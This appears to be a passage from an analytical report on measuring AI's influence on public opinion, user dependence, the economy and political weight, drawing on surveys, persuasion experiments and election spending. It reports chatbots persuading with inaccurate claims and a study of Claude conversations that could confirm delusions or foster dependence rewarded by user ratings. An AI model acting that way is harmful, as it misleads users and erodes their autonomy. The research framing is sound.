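AI's effect on public opinion also depends on how many people are exposed to it. In a September survey of 2,140 Americans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 10% had used AI to decide whom to vote for or planned to. If each of them had one conversation as persuasive as the British average, and every chatbot pushed the same way, average opinion across the whole public would move by 0.9 points at first and by about 0.4 points after a month. It wouldn't move if half the chatbots pushed each way.

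The experiments probably overstate how much chatbots persuade people in daily use, because the researchers told the chatbots to persuade and paid people to take part. Participants in Britain could stop after two exchanges but averaged seven, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will voluntarily sustain long political discussions with a chatbot. Participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

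How much AI influences opinion depends a lot on what its owners train it to do, so m will not necessarily rise as AI becomes more capable. In the British experiments, using ten times more computing power in training added an estimated 1.6 points of persuasion, while two versions of the same OpenAI model with different later training differed by 3.5 points. Extra training made a small open-source model about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's much larger models. About 30% of the factual claims made by the most persuasive combinations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

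Persuading people to act may be a separate process from changing their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who discussed a real petition with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who discussed something non-political. But across the kinds of conversation tested, the effect on attitudes was not correlated with the effect on signing. A modeller therefore can't convert a shift in opinion measured in an experiment into political action at a fixed rate.

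These average effects don't show whether AI makes people's views more alike. In the British experiments, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved by 15.2 points on average, much more than participants as a whole, which suggests that a chatbot that always argued for the same side could narrow the range of opinion. The range might not narrow if people chose chatbots that already agreed with them. Researchers could start by comparing the spread of opinion, as well as the average, in the treatment and control groups.

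### From use to dependence

The most detailed evidence on dependence comes from *Who's in Charge?*, for which researchers from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from about a week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

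The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly rated the potential for these harms. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them. Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of these harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

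The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found that people had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that in 0.018% they had taken actions they regretted or that were otherwise misaligned. These are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice harmed them.

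An AI model rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. Agreement within one level is a loose test on such a short scale, because the model could rate a conversation severe when a person would call it moderate and still pass.

The rate per conversation also doesn't measure how many people are at risk. If severe cases occurred at random, more than half of the people who talk to a chatbot three times a day would have at least one in a year, which would be a mild problem for society as a whole. If the same few users accounted for all the cases, fewer than one in a thousand of these people would be affected, but the problem would be serious for that small group.

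Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment may be becoming more common. Their share of the conversations on which users gave feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why, and the kind of person who gives feedback may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If companies train their models on such ratings, this could create a reinforcing feedback loop, in which people reward behaviour that makes them dependent and the next model does more of it. The study shows that the ratings are higher, but not that training on them increases the behaviour.

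A larger problem for modellers is that the study wasn't designed to measure the quantities in their equations. Sahoo's model, for example, requires the rate at which institutions lose skills they no longer use. *Who's in Charge?* explicitly doesn't count lost skills as disempowerment unless people need them to see the world accurately or act on their values. Someone who can no longer write a letter without AI, but is happy with the letters, isn't disempowered by this definition. To estimate how fast skills decay, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and regularly test them without AI.

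### From AI use to the economy

The polling company Gallup has the longest series here on AI use at work. *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (North State Journal, 2026) reports that 21% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in 2023. That share reached 45% in August 2025, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, and 53% in August 2026, according to Gallup. Daily use rose from 10% to 16% in the year to August 2026.

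These figures are a poor substitute for AI's share of economic activity, the quantity that drives the two-equation model. An employee who checks one email a day with AI counts the same as one who supervises a team of AI agents. The survey also covers only people who have a job, so the same amount of automation can raise or lower the share who use AI. If a call centre with 100 staff, half of whom use AI, replaces 50 people with an automated system, the share rises to 100% if it dismisses the staff who don't use AI and falls to zero if it dismisses those who do.

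The wording of survey questions also matters. In February 2026, 50% of employees told Gallup that they used AI in their role at least a few times a year (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). In the same month, 38% of employed adults told Pew that they used chatbots for tasks at work (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Much of the gap may come from AI that isn't a chatbot, but a model's starting value would differ by 12 percentage points depending on which survey the modeller used.

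Labour's share of national income would be a closer measure of what the theory of gradual disempowerment describes, because it shows how much of the economy's income still goes to people for their work. Statistical offices already calculate it, but recessions and changes in profit margins also affect it, so a fall wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible. Researchers would need to compare otherwise similar industries that adopted AI at different speeds. Even a clear effect of AI on labour's share wouldn't show how AI affects workers' political influence.

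### From the economy to political weight

Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Two networks spent most of this money. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. A model that simply copied the fossil fuel lobby, with all AI companies lobbying against limits, would therefore misrepresent the current situation. It is unclear whether the split would survive rules that seriously reduced the companies' profits.

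Neither network gained much from its spending in the most visible races. The two spent over $20 million on one New York primary, most of it to support Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law. Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate who lost. On the same day, voters across the country rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

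Election results can't show that the industry has little political power, because donors choose their races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Donations to candidates in safe seats win few extra races but may earn goodwill from people who will write the laws. A ballot measure is also unusual, because voters make the decision themselves and no legislature can ignore them. People may also have rejected data centres because of noise or electricity bills.

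Even if American voters still have nearly all of their political weight, we could infer very little about the future from that. All the curves compared in the two-equation model start at full weight when AI's share is small, so we can't use an election held now to distinguish between them. We would need the same measurement at several levels of automation, or from places that differ a lot in how much they rely on AI.

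### From perceived harm to support for limits

*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults, found that 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

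Public concern rose in September 2026, so surveys from before and after give some idea of what such a change consists of:

| Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 63% (February 2026) | 64% (late September 2026) |
| There should be more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
| AI is a top-five issue for the president and Congress | 11% (August 2026) | 21% (October 2026) |

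The first row compares Gottfried and colleagues with Labow. The two surveys come from different pollsters, and more people answered "not sure" in the earlier one, so small changes between them are not meaningful. The other rows come from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which repeats its questions. Views on whether AI needs limits moved only slightly, but the number of people who consider it urgent nearly doubled in two months.

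The two-equation model represents public support with a single number, x, but these surveys suggest that it needs at least two, one for the share of people who support regulation and one for the share who rank AI among their top issues. With limits of strength 2 and AI doing a fifth of the work, 63% support was enough to stop AI's growth in the model. Support for regulation is above 63% in the surveys, but the share who rank AI among their top issues is far below it. The history of climate policy suggests that politicians can probably ignore a view that most people hold but few vote on.

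An average can also hide a growing divide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals with this worry rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%. Regulation is less divisive so far. In the University of Southern California survey, 68% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats thought the government was doing too little.

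AI should have more influence on the people who use it most, but comparing users with non-users in these surveys doesn't give a causal estimate of m, because people who like AI are more likely to use it in the first place. In the same survey, 73% of daily users thought the government was doing too little, compared with 76% of people who never use AI, but this small gap doesn't show that AI has little effect. Navigator Research found a much wider gap in feelings: 26% of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 58% of people who rarely or never use it. Using AI may make people less anxious, or less anxious people may be more likely to use it.

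### Which links still lack a measurement

The evidence is strongest at the start of the chain:

| Link | Is the evidence causal? | Period covered | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to opinion | Yes, in paid experiments | One month | Movement on a 100-point scale |
| Use to dependence | No | One week, plus a year of user feedback | Warning signs within single conversations |
| AI use to the economy | No | Since 2023 | Employees who say they use AI |
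| Economy to political weight | No | One election | Campaign money and results |
| Perceived harm to support for limits | No | Since 2021 for concern, ten months for regulation | Answers to survey questions |

None of this provides a usable value for two of the quantities in the model, one of which is m. Measuring m would be expensive but not difficult. Researchers could give a random half of a large group free access to a good chatbot for six months, without telling the chatbot to persuade anyone, and then ask everyone in the group about limits on AI.

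The other is political weight, which can't be randomised. The best available approach may be for researchers to record what the public wanted, what the companies wanted and what happened for every proposed law on AI. If the public's side won less often as AI's share grew, the public's political weight would be falling. Researchers would have to leave out laws on which the two sides agree, since those can't show who had the influence. A trend could take a decade to appear, which is a good reason to start now.

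### A hindcast that modellers could run now

The link from AI's growth to public concern is the one that modellers can already test against a record. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives six years of answers to the same Pew question, and Gottfried and colleagues give four years of figures for ChatGPT use:

| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | Have used ChatGPT |
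|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | No figure |
| 2022 | 38% | No figure |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

Pew changed the wording of the question about ChatGPT in 2026, so the last increase is less certain than the others.

The two-equation model predicts that support grows faster as AI's share increases, unless AI's influence on opinion cancels out the harm people perceive. It also predicts that opinion moves most easily when it is near 50%. But the table shows that concern jumped by 14 points in the year after ChatGPT appeared and then stayed flat while use more than doubled. No fixed set of parameter values can produce both the jump and the plateau.

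People may respond to how fast AI is spreading instead of how far it has spread, which would be another shifting baseline. That would explain the jump, but it would also predict some rise in 2025 and 2026, when use grew by about 10 points a year. People may instead respond mainly to the news, which covered ChatGPT heavily in 2023. They may also have perceived more harm after 2023, with AI's influence on opinion cancelling out the effect. The national totals can't show which of these explanations is right.

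Age groups might. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults, and Park reports that young adults' concern kept climbing while the national figure stood still. A modeller could therefore do the following:

1. Collect Pew's figures for concern and ChatGPT use in each age group.
2. Build three versions of the opinion equation, in which people respond to the level of AI use, to its recent growth, or to the amount of news about AI.
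3. Fit each version to 2021–2024, using the recorded figures as inputs, as Lackner and colleagues did with unemployment and temperature.
4. Predict concern in each age group for 2025 and 2026, and compare the errors with a forecast that nothing changes after 2024.
5. Repeat the test with Gallup's figures for AI use at work, to see whether the best version depends on the measure of AI use.

For the public as a whole, the no-change forecast would have been wrong by only one point in each year, which is too small an error for any model to improve on convincingly. The age groups are a better test of whether a model has captured something real. The dataset is still small, so the modeller should fit only two or three parameters.

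People can be concerned about AI without supporting limits on it, so Navigator Research's question about regulation would be a useful separate check once its data cover more than a year. The test uses recorded AI use as an input, so it can't show whether the public can change that use. But it would take few resources, and a failure would be informative. If none of the versions beats the no-change forecast, modellers would do better to treat public opinion about AI as a set of fixed scenarios than to calculate it from an equation that has failed.
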